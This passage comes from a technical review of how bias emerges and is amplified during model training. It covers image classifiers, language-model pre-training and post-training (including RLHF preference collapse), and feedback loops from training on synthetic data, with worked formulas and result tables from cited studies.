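For example, suppose a model has one parameter, x. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and the minority's is w(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at x = c. The weight w is small because the minority is small. The total loss is lowest at x = wc/(1 + w). If w is 0.01, this is about 1% of the way from the majority's best value to the minority's.

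So a model with a single parameter fits the minority badly even when fully trained. A large network may be able to fit the minority by changing its parameters slightly, in ways that hardly affect its predictions for the majority.

That small change can take a long time. Near the stereotypical solution, the majority's part of the loss is almost flat and the minority adds only a small gradient, so each training step is tiny. Bachoc and colleagues prove that shrinking the remaining distance to a fraction ε of its starting value takes at least (1/Λ) log(1/ε) units of training time, where Λ is the greatest curvature of the total loss. This lower bound doesn't depend on the size of the minority, so the evidence that smaller groups take longer to catch up comes mainly from experiments.

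In one of these, the task was to distinguish cars from trucks, and the training data included all the trucks but only about 3% of the cars. Bachoc and colleagues first trained an 11-million-parameter network, ResNet-18, on the majority's loss alone, then on all the data until it settled near the representative solution. This second stage took 469 epochs on average, yet the parameters changed by only about 0.6% in relative terms. Two models with almost identical parameters can therefore differ in whether they have learned the minority.

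The figure of 469 epochs comes from a deliberately bad starting point. In a related test, a network with ordinary random starting values took about 100 epochs to reach 99% accuracy overall and about 140 to reach 99% on the minority. Starting from the stereotypical solution raised the minority figure to about 600. A developer who watched only overall accuracy would have stopped too early in either case, but with an ordinary start the minority took about 40% longer, rather than several hundred per cent longer.

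The delay also depends on the network. Bachoc and colleagues took CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, and removed most of the images from one class. They recorded when accuracy reached 90% overall and when it reached 90% on the reduced class. The table shows the extra training time the reduced class needed, as a percentage of the time taken to reach 90% overall.

| Network | Parameters | 1% of the class kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
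|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| VGG19 | 20 million | 280% | 152% | 112% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 157% | 86% | 68% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

Larger networks usually needed less extra training, but design mattered too. VGG19 needed far more than ResNet-50, although the two are similar in size. Switching to AdamW, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, did not remove the delay.

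These figures describe accuracy on the training data, and a model can memorise training examples without learning anything it can apply to new ones. Bachoc and colleagues show the difference in another experiment, which used census records to predict who has a high income. The minority was high-income women, about 3% of the data. The experiment used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees to make a prediction, so longer training means more trees.

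| Training time (seconds) | Minority accuracy, training data | Minority accuracy, new data | Overall accuracy, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 86.8% |
| 7.7 | 67% | 60% | 86.8% |
| 38.0 | 80% | 60% | 86.2% |
| 82.9 | 85% | 60% | 85.8% |

After the first few seconds, further training made the model look much fairer on the training data but did not improve its predictions for high-income women it had not seen. On the CIFAR-10 images, however, accuracy on the rare class eventually caught up on new pictures too. Both experiments define the minority partly or wholly by the answer the model has to predict. Every error on a high-income woman is a prediction of low income, so the census figures don't measure errors on other women.

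### The favoured group can change twice

In the cases so far, training first favours whatever is easy or common, and the disadvantage of the rest then shrinks. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) measured bias as the difference in error between two groups, and found that the advantage can pass from one group to the other and back.

In their model, each example is a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each feature. Each group forms a cloud of points, and the two clouds may differ in size, position and variance (how widely the points are scattered). Each group also has its own linear rule for turning features into labels. In a hiring example, years of experience might be a slightly better predictor of success for one group, and test scores a slightly better predictor for the other. A single linear classifier must use the same weights for both groups. It is trained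 on each example only once, so it can't memorise them.

When there are many features, the randomness of individual examples averages out. Jain and colleagues could therefore calculate how the classifier changes over time. They tracked how closely its weights align with the line between the centres of the two clouds, how closely they align with each group's rule, and how large the weights are overall. The first two kinds of alignment develop at different speeds:

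- Alignment with the line between the centres takes a time of about 1 / (η(v + Δ)).
- Alignment with the groups' rules takes about 1 / (ηΔ).

Here η is the learning rate, v grows with the distance between the clouds, and Δ is the average variance weighted by group size. Because v is added to Δ, the classifier always learns the position of the clouds before the rules, and much sooner if the clouds are far apart. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, v is 100, Δ is 0.2 and η is 0.03. The time is then about 0.33 for the position and 167 for the rules, measured in training examples divided by the number of features. The overall size of the weights has a third timescale, about half that of the rules when the learning rate is small.

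In that example, one group supplies 75% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while the other supplies 25% and has a variance of 0.5. The table, calculated from these settings, shows which group has the lower error at each stage.

| Stage | What decides | Larger group | Smaller group | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Class imbalance within the group, and group size | More lopsided, 75% | Less lopsided, 25% | Larger |
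| Middle | Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.71 | Smaller |
| Late | Group share × standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.18 | Larger |

Early in training, the classifier can roughly separate the two clouds but has learned little about either rule. This is enough to do well on a group whose members mostly share a label. If most of the larger group are positive, for example, predicting "positive" for that group is usually right.

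Variance becomes the main influence because each update is proportional to the example's feature values. Widely scattered points have larger values, so they move the weights further. When the two rules are similar and the clouds' positions have no effect, the groups' initial learning speeds differ by roughly the ratio of their standard deviations. Here the smaller group learns about 2.2 times as fast and overtakes the larger one.

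The weights eventually settle between the two groups' rules. With a small learning rate, they end up closer to the rule of the group whose share of the data multiplied by its standard deviation is larger. That group can be the minority. For example, if one group has 30% of the data and a standard deviation of 3, and the other has 70% and a standard deviation of 1, the products are 0.9 and 0.7, so the weights end up closer to the smaller group's rule.

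Jain and colleagues reproduced these switches with small neural networks. In one experiment, the digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other, and the network had to detect whether a digit had been rotated. Brightness stood in for variance. The network did better at first on a group with only 10% of the images but much greater brightness, and later did better on the other group. When the share of rotated digits differed between the groups, an additional early stage appeared, as the theory predicts. With CIFAR-10 photographs, changing the groups' shares made almost no difference until late in training. Someone testing a half-trained model could therefore misidentify which group is at a disadvantage.

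### One shared model or two separate ones

Jain and colleagues' classifier has to compromise because two groups share one model. Subramonian and colleagues ask how much of the gap between groups is due to this sharing. Their measure is a ratio:

ADD = ODD / EDD

ODD, the observed disparity, is the gap between the two groups' errors on new data when one model is trained on both groups' pooled data. EDD, the expected disparity, is the gap when each group has a model trained on its own data. Suppose the shared model has errors of 0.30 and 0.10 for the two groups, a gap of 0.20, while the separate models have errors of 0.25 and 0.15, a gap of 0.10. The ratio of ODD to EDD is then 2, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

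The ratio can mislead. Both gaps ignore direction, so the ratio can be 1 even if the group that does worse under the shared model is not the one that does worse under separate models. If the separate models have nearly equal errors, even a trivial gap in the shared model produces a huge ratio. And the ratio can be below 1 because the gap between the separate models is large, even if the shared model isn't especially good for any group.

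Subramonian and colleagues calculated the ratio for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large parameters. To imitate the effect of a network's size, they applied it to random combinations of the features and varied their number. They found amplification even with groups of equal size, and it did not depend on misleading shortcuts. The groups still differed in the variance of their features and in the rule linking features to labels, so a compromise between the two rules may suit one group better than the other.

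The ratio depended strongly on the number of parameters relative to the number of training examples. When the data had more features than examples, amplification peaked where the numbers of parameters and examples were equal, and the ratio stayed above 1 for larger models. The smallest models had a ratio close to 1.

To study training time, Subramonian and colleagues used a known approximation, in which a weaker penalty on large parameters corresponds to longer training. After a short time the ratio was about 1 for models of every size. What came next depended on size:

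- With more parameters than examples, longer training raised the ratio until it levelled off above 1.
- With fewer parameters than examples, longer training lowered it until it levelled off below 1.
- With about as many parameters as examples, the ratio first fell and then rose, so the best stopping point was somewhere in the middle.

A test with a neural network shows that factors other than size matter. Subramonian and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, grouped by colour, and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. As training continued, the gap between the separate models for each colour grew, because the green model learned from much worse labels. The shared model kept a small gap, since red and green digits follow the same rule and the cleaner red examples helped with the green ones. Longer training therefore produced dampening. Sharing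 a model seems to hurt when groups need different rules and to help when one group's data can make up for faults in the other's.

### Should training be longer or shorter?

Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis favour stopping early, which Subramonian and colleagues suggest can prevent amplification. The advice conflicts less than it seems to, because the studies measure different things under different conditions.

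| Study and conditions | Measure of bias | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, group easier to recognise than class | Association in predictions against association in data | Amplification falls, then rises slightly |
| Hall and colleagues, class easier to recognise than group | The same | Early dampening mostly disappears |
| Bachoc and colleagues, rare minority | Minority accuracy, mainly on training data | Minority catches up slowly |
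| Zhao and Thrampoulidis, rare classes | Order in which the network learns the classes | Benefit of reweighting disappears |
| Jain and colleagues, two rules and one linear classifier | Difference in error between groups | Favoured group can switch |
| Subramonian and colleagues, more parameters than examples | Gap in shared model divided by gap in separate models | Amplification rises |
| Subramonian and colleagues, fewer parameters than examples | The same | Dampening increases |

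Longer training makes the most sense when a model has the capacity to learn its minority examples but has not yet done so. Once a model with many parameters has begun to fit noise, and its error on new data has stopped falling for the worse-off group, it makes more sense to stop. The same run can pass through both stages. In the census experiment, a few seconds of extra training raised accuracy on high-income women outside the training data from 53% to 60%, and the remaining extra training brought no further improvement.

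Zhao and Thrampoulidis's argument for stopping early applies only to reweighted training. At step 100, their ordinary network could not yet separate the rare classes from the common ones. The reweighted network had learned all four classes by then, so stopping early preserved a benefit that would otherwise have faded.

A ratio near 1 is not a sufficient reason to stop training either. In Subramonian and colleagues' calculations, the ratio starts there because neither the shared model nor the separate ones have learned much. A developer who stopped at that point would avoid amplification but would deploy a poor model. Early stopping can sacrifice less accuracy than this, at least on some tests. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness Dynamics During Training* that stopping one language model's training early would have reduced accuracy by 1.7% and improved their fairness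 measure by 92.5%.

Small and linear models leave out much of what happens in larger ones. A linear classifier can't move from simple patterns to complex ones, as a deep network can, because it can learn only simple ones. Subramonian and colleagues point out that their model often can't reproduce even a single nonlinear unit of a neural network, so it may miss some causes of amplification. Jain and colleagues' classifier is never trained on the same example twice, so it can't memorise examples, whereas Bachoc and colleagues trained their networks on the same images hundreds of times. Hall and colleagues studied only images, with two classes and two groups, and chose groups that were easy to recognise. A model may find someone's dialect or social class much harder to detect than an inverted picture. If so, their results would suggest that bias is dampened early in training.

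Hall and colleagues suggest choosing a model's size, penalty and training time by measuring amplification alongside accuracy on data kept out of training. This requires knowing which group each example belongs to and having enough examples from the minority. If a minority makes up 3% of 1,000 test cases, that is only 30 cases, and a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Differences between successive checkpoints would often be too small to detect.

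## When do language models acquire their biases, and does later training strengthen them?

Language models seem to acquire most of their stereotyped associations very early in pre-training, at about the time they learn to predict ordinary text. Later training leaves these associations largely in place, but it can make the model's answers considerably more or less biased. The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 780 checkpoints.

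### Scoring a model with pairs of sentences

A half-trained language model often can't answer questions, but it assigns a probability to any sentence. Yahia and colleagues therefore used two collections of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. For example, one describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely, allowing for length:

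bias score = share of pairs where log P(stereotyped) / length > log P(anti-stereotyped) / length

Length is in bytes, roughly the number of characters. Suppose the "lazy" sentence has 45 bytes and a log-probability of −54, and the "diligent" one has 49 bytes and −60. Dividing by length gives −1.20 and −1.22 per byte. The "lazy" sentence scores higher, so the pair counts as stereotyped, however small or large the margin.

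A score of 50% on CrowS-Pairs is supposed to mean no overall preference, but it is an imperfect baseline. Before any training, the language model OLMo 2 1B scored 46% overall and only 21% on the pairs about religion. It had learned nothing about religion, so the wording and length of the sentences probably explain the low score. Changes in the score during training are therefore more informative than its distance from 50%.

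### An early rise and a long plateau

OLMo 2 1B has about a billion parameters. Its pre-training took 1.9 million steps and covered 4 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). A much shorter phase, mid-training, then used a different selection of text, and post-training followed. The table gives the model's CrowS-Pairs scores. The last column shows language ability, measured as the typical probability the model gave to the correct final word of a passage.

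| Checkpoint | Overall | Gender | Race or colour | Nationality | Language ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 38.4% | 0% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pre-training) | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 46.3% | 7% |
| Step 130,000 (6.8%) | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 50.9% | 15% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 53.2% | 21% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% | 18% |
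| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 57.9% | 16% |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquired its biases in the first 130,000 steps of pre-training, when its bias score rose most sharply. Almost two thirds of the total rise came in the first 10,000 steps. Over the remaining 93% of pre-training, the overall score rose only 1.6 points, although the model's language ability continued to improve. The larger OLMo 2 models (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Pythia 1B also acquired their biases early.

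This bias did not fade, unlike the early bias of some small image classifiers, which shrank as they learned the exceptions. A language model is trained to predict text, so if the text contains stereotypes, reproducing them improves its predictions.

Yahia and colleagues tested this explanation by counting how often words occur near each other in samples of the training text. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares the observed frequency of a pair of words with the frequency expected by chance:

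PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u and v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

If "Italy" appeared near "lazy" four times as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) would be 2. If it appeared near "diligent" twice as often, the PMI would be 1, and the difference of 1 would mean that "Italy" was more strongly associated with the stereotype in the text. Yahia and colleagues correlated this difference with the model's preference across the sentence pairs, adjusting for sentence length and word frequency. Untrained models showed no positive correlation. A positive correlation became consistently significant from step 2,000 and persisted through post-training.

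The models therefore tended to favour stereotypes where their training text did. The study shows when the models acquired this bias, but a correlation of this kind can't show whether they amplified it by favouring stereotypes more strongly than the text did.

### Random seeds and data recipes

Two training runs on the same data can differ because of the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a 410-million-parameter model that an earlier project, PolyPythias, had trained with different seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%.

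That category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the spread amounts to 14 pairs. The standard deviation between seeds was 5.9 points, about what 72 coin tosses per model would produce. Many pairs may have been near-ties that could have gone either way. For race, with 508 pairs, the spread was under 7 points. Choosing the seed with the best score is not a promising remedy in any case, because the seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet.

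The choice of training text made a larger difference overall. Among 25 one-billion-parameter models trained on different data recipes, CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%. But the effects were hard to predict:

- Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests. It moved the race scores in opposite directions.
- Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.
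- Mixing two collections in equal parts gave a StereoSet score of 61.4%. A 75–25 mix gave 63.5%, higher than either collection alone.

Many of these differences are within the margin of error, about two points either way for each score. Yahia and colleagues also did not train any recipe with several seeds, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### What post-training leaves in place

The overall score barely changed during post-training, partly because increases for some groups offset decreases for others. Between the end of mid-training and the final model, the score for nationality rose by 4.6 points and the score for race fell by 3.7.

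Yahia and colleagues also looked for the internal causes of the bias. They ran each sentence through a model normally and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then added random noise to the word that names the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. Finally, they kept the noise but restored a single activation from the normal run. The share of the lost preference that returned indicates how much that activation contributes:

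recovery = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

For gender in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the average preference was 0.241 in the normal run and 0.145 with noise. Restoring the first layer's activation at the group word recovered 70% of the difference.

They repeated this with activations swapped between the original and post-trained versions of three models. At the group word in the first layer, an activation from the other version restored the preference almost as well as the model's own, with a difference in recovery of at most 0.024. Post-training evidently left the internal representation of the stereotype mostly intact, but it did change the strength of some preferences. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2, though the fall was within the margin of error.

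The noise removed only 40% of the gender preference in OLMo 2. Some of the rest may be unrelated to the group, for instance if the stereotyped word is more common in English. A model can also keep an internal association while learning not to express it, so these results are weak evidence of how it will answer a user.

### How preference training can drown out a minority

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, can strengthen a bias even if it works exactly as designed. People choose between two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers as they would. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty, weighted by a number β, discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

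Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analysed the result of this process for a choice between two answers. In terms of odds (a 75% preference is odds of 3 to 1), their formula amounts to:

odds after training = odds in the starting model × (odds among the raters)^(1/β)

The raters' preference thus multiplies the starting model's preference instead of replacing it. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical cases.

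| Starting model prefers A | Raters prefer A | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 70% | 60% | 78% | 99% |
| 80% | 30% | 63% | Under 1% |

In the second row, the trained model has a stronger preference than both the starting model and the raters. In the third row, the raters' preference is opposite to the starting model's, and training weakens or reverses the model's preference. A small β exaggerates the raters' preference. With no penalty (β = 0), a 51–49 split among raters would lead the model to give the majority's answer every time.

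Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the model, preference collapse. If the starting model gives an answer a probability of zero, that probability stays at zero however many raters prefer the answer. Stopping training early reduces the problem but can't eliminate it, because the target itself is biased. Amplification here is measured against the raters' preferences, not the training text.

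Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models usually gave one answer in each pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward models were more evenly divided. This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it may seem, because two answers can differ hugely in probability while expressing the same view. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that a long answer has a much lower probability than a short one, since each additional word multiplies the probability by another fraction.

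Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety among plausible answers. With β set to 1, it reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

### Post-training that amplifies opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested amplification directly by controlling the post-training data. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They rewrote each question in 25 ways and varied the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100%. They then trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with combinations of three methods:

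- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers from the model and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.

The agreement score is the share of questions on which the model agrees with the first group, out of those on which it agrees with either group. Amplification is how much this score exceeds the share in the data.

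All five combinations of methods amplified the imbalance on questions the training data covered. The amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead of their likeliest answers, so choosing the likeliest answer can't be the only cause. Mixing general training data in with the opinions didn't remove it either. On questions the data didn't cover, the models still shifted towards the more common group, but by less than the imbalance in the data.

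The training method affected bias amplification more than the choice of model did. Combinations of methods ending in GRPO amplified bias least, while supervised fine-tuning alone and combinations ending in DPO amplified it more. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data.

These experiments test amplification better than the sentence pairs do, because the baseline is known exactly. But they are artificial, since ordinary post-training data rarely contains 25 versions of the same political question. Liu and colleagues found that three standard tests of social bias did not consistently detect the changes in opinion. An unchanged score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that post-training has not changed a model's outputs.

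OLMo 3's stories about workers also included more women after post-training. Gadhia and colleagues compared the model before post-training with its three later stages. The odds that it would make a worker of unstated gender a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half the workers had been women before post-training, the last figure would mean that about 76% were women afterward. But carpenters and mechanics remained overwhelmingly male, so occupational stereotypes persisted.

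Part of the first jump may come from a change in prompts. The original model had to continue a first-person description, whereas the later ones were told to write a story. The three later stages shared a prompt, but the margins of error for their figures overlap widely. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of a steady rise from stage to stage than they appear to be.

### Stereotypes beneath acceptable answers

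A model may give unobjectionable answers and still process stereotyped and counter-stereotyped material differently. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted a psychological test that times people as they sort words into categories. People tend to sort more slowly when the required pairings contradict a common association. For models, Lee and Lai counted the tokens produced during reasoning instead of measuring time.

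Four models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, consistently used more tokens when the pairings went against the association. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed a reversed or inconsistent pattern, which *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* attributes to safety mechanisms that flagged or rejected sensitive associations. The extra tokens suggest that these pairings were harder for the first four models to process, but they don't show that the models would treat anyone unfairly, or at which stage of training the difference arose.

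Hidden associations may still affect a model's decisions. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found them in all ten models they tested, most strongly for race and socioeconomic status. Stronger associations predicted more discrimination in simulated medical decisions.

Whether reasoning helps is less clear. Jia and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings. The effect varied with the model and the type of stereotype, which may explain some of the disagreement. A reduction that large without retraining would mean that a model can express a bias much less even though the source of the bias is unchanged.

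### Does debiasing have to happen in pre-training?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training, but their results support only the narrower claim that the usual kinds of post-training do not erase stereotyped associations. They did not test post-training designed to remove stereotypes, so they can't rule out that it would work. They also did not find a reliable way to remove stereotypes in pre-training, since their 25 data recipes had mixed effects. An earlier study by Itzhak and colleagues also identified pre-training as the main source of cognitive biases, a different set from the stereotypes Yahia and colleagues studied.

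Liu and colleagues' results partly support both sides. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix of opinions removed even extreme preferences. DPO was less effective and needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to correct an extreme preference. However, these preferences had come from earlier fine-tuning, and associations learned from trillions of words in pretraining may be harder to remove.

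Corrections made late in training may also be fragile. In one test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models further on the opposing group's answers. Among models with three stages of post-training, this flipped 25% to 28% of answers in those that had favoured the same party throughout, and 62% to 83% in those whose original preference had been reversed by a later stage. A developer who corrects a bias in post-training would therefore need to test for it again after every later round of fine-tuning.

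The case for acting in pre-training also depends on what developers want to prevent. Sentence scores are relevant if they are concerned about what a model has absorbed. For a hiring assistant, the model's recommendations matter more, and nobody has shown that lowering its CrowS-Pairs score makes them fairer. Yahia and colleagues tried a question-answering test, but the early checkpoints often gave no valid answer or favoured a particular answer letter regardless of the question. It is therefore still unknown when bias appears in models' answers.

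Model size is another limitation. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and the experiments on internal causes used models with at most 1.5 billion. Larger models with longer and more varied post-training may learn to override an association more reliably than these did. They may also learn to pass the tests while the association remains.

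## Does bias compound when models learn from earlier models' outputs?

Training models on earlier models' outputs can make bias grow from one generation to the next, but it does not always do so. The result depends on how models produce their outputs, who or what selects among them, whether each model continues from the previous one, and how much new human data is added.

### A 60% share over ten rounds

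Suppose people have written a collection of stories about doctors, and 60% of the doctors are men. A model learns this share exactly and writes new stories. The next model learns only from those, and so on.

If each model draws at random according to the probabilities it has learned, the share of men stays at 60% on average. In any one chain of models, the share drifts because a finite sample rarely contains exactly 60% men. With 1,000 stories per round, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points after one round and 4.9 after ten. With 100 stories, it is 4.9 points after one round and 15 after ten. If a round contains only men or only women, all later rounds will too. Every chain eventually reaches that point, and 60% of chains end with only men.

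If each model always chooses the likelier option, as in the earlier example of the hidden cook, all the doctors are men after one round. Sampling at a temperature slightly below 1 leads to the same place more slowly. At 0.8, each round raises the odds to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25. The odds start at 1.5 (60 to 40), so after n rounds they are:

odds = 1.5^(1.25^n)

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
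|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men | 60% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 77.5% | 97.8% |

The first model differs from its data by 2.4 points, which is easy to dismiss when looking at that model alone. The change from one model to the next gets larger for a while, reaching about 5 points when the share is near 80%.

Now suppose that a fixed part of each round's training data, h, is new human writing in which 60% of the doctors are still men:

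share in the next training set = h × 60% + (1 − h) × share in the model's outputs

The share settles at the point where the human data lowers it as much as the sampling raises it. The table shows the result at a temperature of 0.8.

| Human data in each round | Men in the training data, eventually | Men in the outputs, eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 85% |
| 10% | 92% | 95% |
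| None | 100% | 100% |

Human data helps much less if the model always chooses the more likely option. When people write half of the training data in each round, the share of doctors in the data who are men settles at 80%. Men are still the majority, so the model still makes every doctor a man.

### How far can the bias go?

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved a general limit on this kind of growth. They considered a photo service where some users write their own tags and others accept the model's. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on all the data so far.

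The limit depends on a property called consistent calibration. A training method has it if, whatever the bias in the data, the bias in the model's outputs differs from it by no more than a small amount δ on average. If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, then in every later round:

amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

The formula comes from solving for the bias at which the data stops changing. Suppose the training data has an excess bias e over the original human data. The model's labels then have an excess of at most e + δ, and they make up k/(m + k) of the new data. The human labels have no excess. At the upper limit, the excess in the data stops changing when e = (e + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives e = δk/m. The model's outputs add δ to this, so their excess is at most δ(m + k)/m. If δ is 2 points and people label half of the new data, amplification cannot exceed 4 points. If they label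 a fifth, the limit is 10 points.

In the doctor example, the formula gives too low a limit if δ is taken from the first round. At a temperature of 0.8, the worst single round adds about 5 points, so with 20% human data the limit is 25 points, exactly where the outputs settle. The first round adds only 2.4 points, which would give a limit of 12. Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model in their own experiments, and they acknowledge that this estimate can be too low.

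The results of their experiments varied widely by task. In one, half of the training pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 when it supplied half. The model roughly reproduced the proportions in its data even though it always gave the most likely label. Earlier research had found that networks that fit their training examples exactly often reproduce these proportions when they are uncertain.

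The activity pictures from imSitu were much less stable. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the training labels were female, about 70% overall. The first model already labelled 90% of the people as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when one fifth of the labels came from humans and 95% when half did. The first training run therefore caused most of the amplification, and feedback added the rest. Labels for mostly male activities became more male at the same time, so an overall average could have hidden both changes.

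For text, the researchers had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences in two ways. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely words, here those that together had 90% of the probability. Beam search looks for the most likely continuation as a whole. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which exceeded the estimated limit. Toxic language became less common, falling from 23% of the original text to 14.5% of the first model's beam-search outputs and 11.5% of the last model's. A feedback loop can exaggerate a model's departure from its data, whether the model produces too much of something or too little.

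### Model collapse

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when models train on earlier models' outputs. Rare cases disappear first, and eventually the outputs may all look alike. One reason is random drift. If 1% of examples show a certain group and each generation trains on 100 examples, there is a 37% chance that the next generation's training data will include none from that group. Collapse can therefore remove a minority from the data even if no model is biased toward the majority.

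In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) followed chains of image models for up to 40 generations. In some chains, each classifier learned from labels assigned by the previous one. On coloured pictures of digits, where colour defined the group, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On the digits taken from photographs of house numbers, two measures of the gap between groups also rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

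In other chains, each image generator learned from the previous generator's pictures. With photographs of celebrities, the gender that the researchers treated as the minority eventually vanished from the outputs. But collapse can also produce a bias that has little to do with the original one. The celebrity pictures drifted towards the label that had been less common, and one set of digits ended up resembling an 8 and another a 3. A more balanced set of faces kept its balance of groups and classes, although the pictures deteriorated badly.

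Wyllie and colleagues also found that these failures are easy to miss. When they tested each classifier against labels from the one before it, accuracy was close to 100% and the groups seemed to be treated almost equally. They could see the decline only when they compared the results with the original data. A developer who checks each new model against its own training set could therefore approve every model in the chain, even as the models get steadily worse.

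Training on an equal mix of real and synthetic data slowed the decline considerably. The researchers also tried choosing training examples so that each combination of group and class had a similar share. This usually helped the chains of classifiers but was less reliable for generators, partly because repeating a small group's examples also exposes that group to more rounds of copying. Their main experiments were a worst case because all the training data came from the previous model, while data from the web comes from many models and many years.

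### Does fairness fail before quality?

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and they call this "fairness collapse". In an experiment published in August 2026, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on the human-written biographies described earlier, then ran five rounds of training on synthetic ones.

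They produced the synthetic biographies in two ways. In the seeded version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, so about half of the text was synthetic. In the few-shot version, they gave the model three real biographies and it wrote a new one. They also compared recursive training, in which each round continued from the latest model, with training that restarted from the same earlier model each round.

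To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each of 28 professions, they took the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women. They squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root to get the opportunity gap. The table shows this gap in percentage points for recursive training, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The control model kept training on the human biographies.

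| Extra rounds | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text: gap | Human text: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% | 12.6 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% | 11.3 | 38.2% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% | 12.4 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% | 12.6 | 34.6% |
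| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% | – | – |

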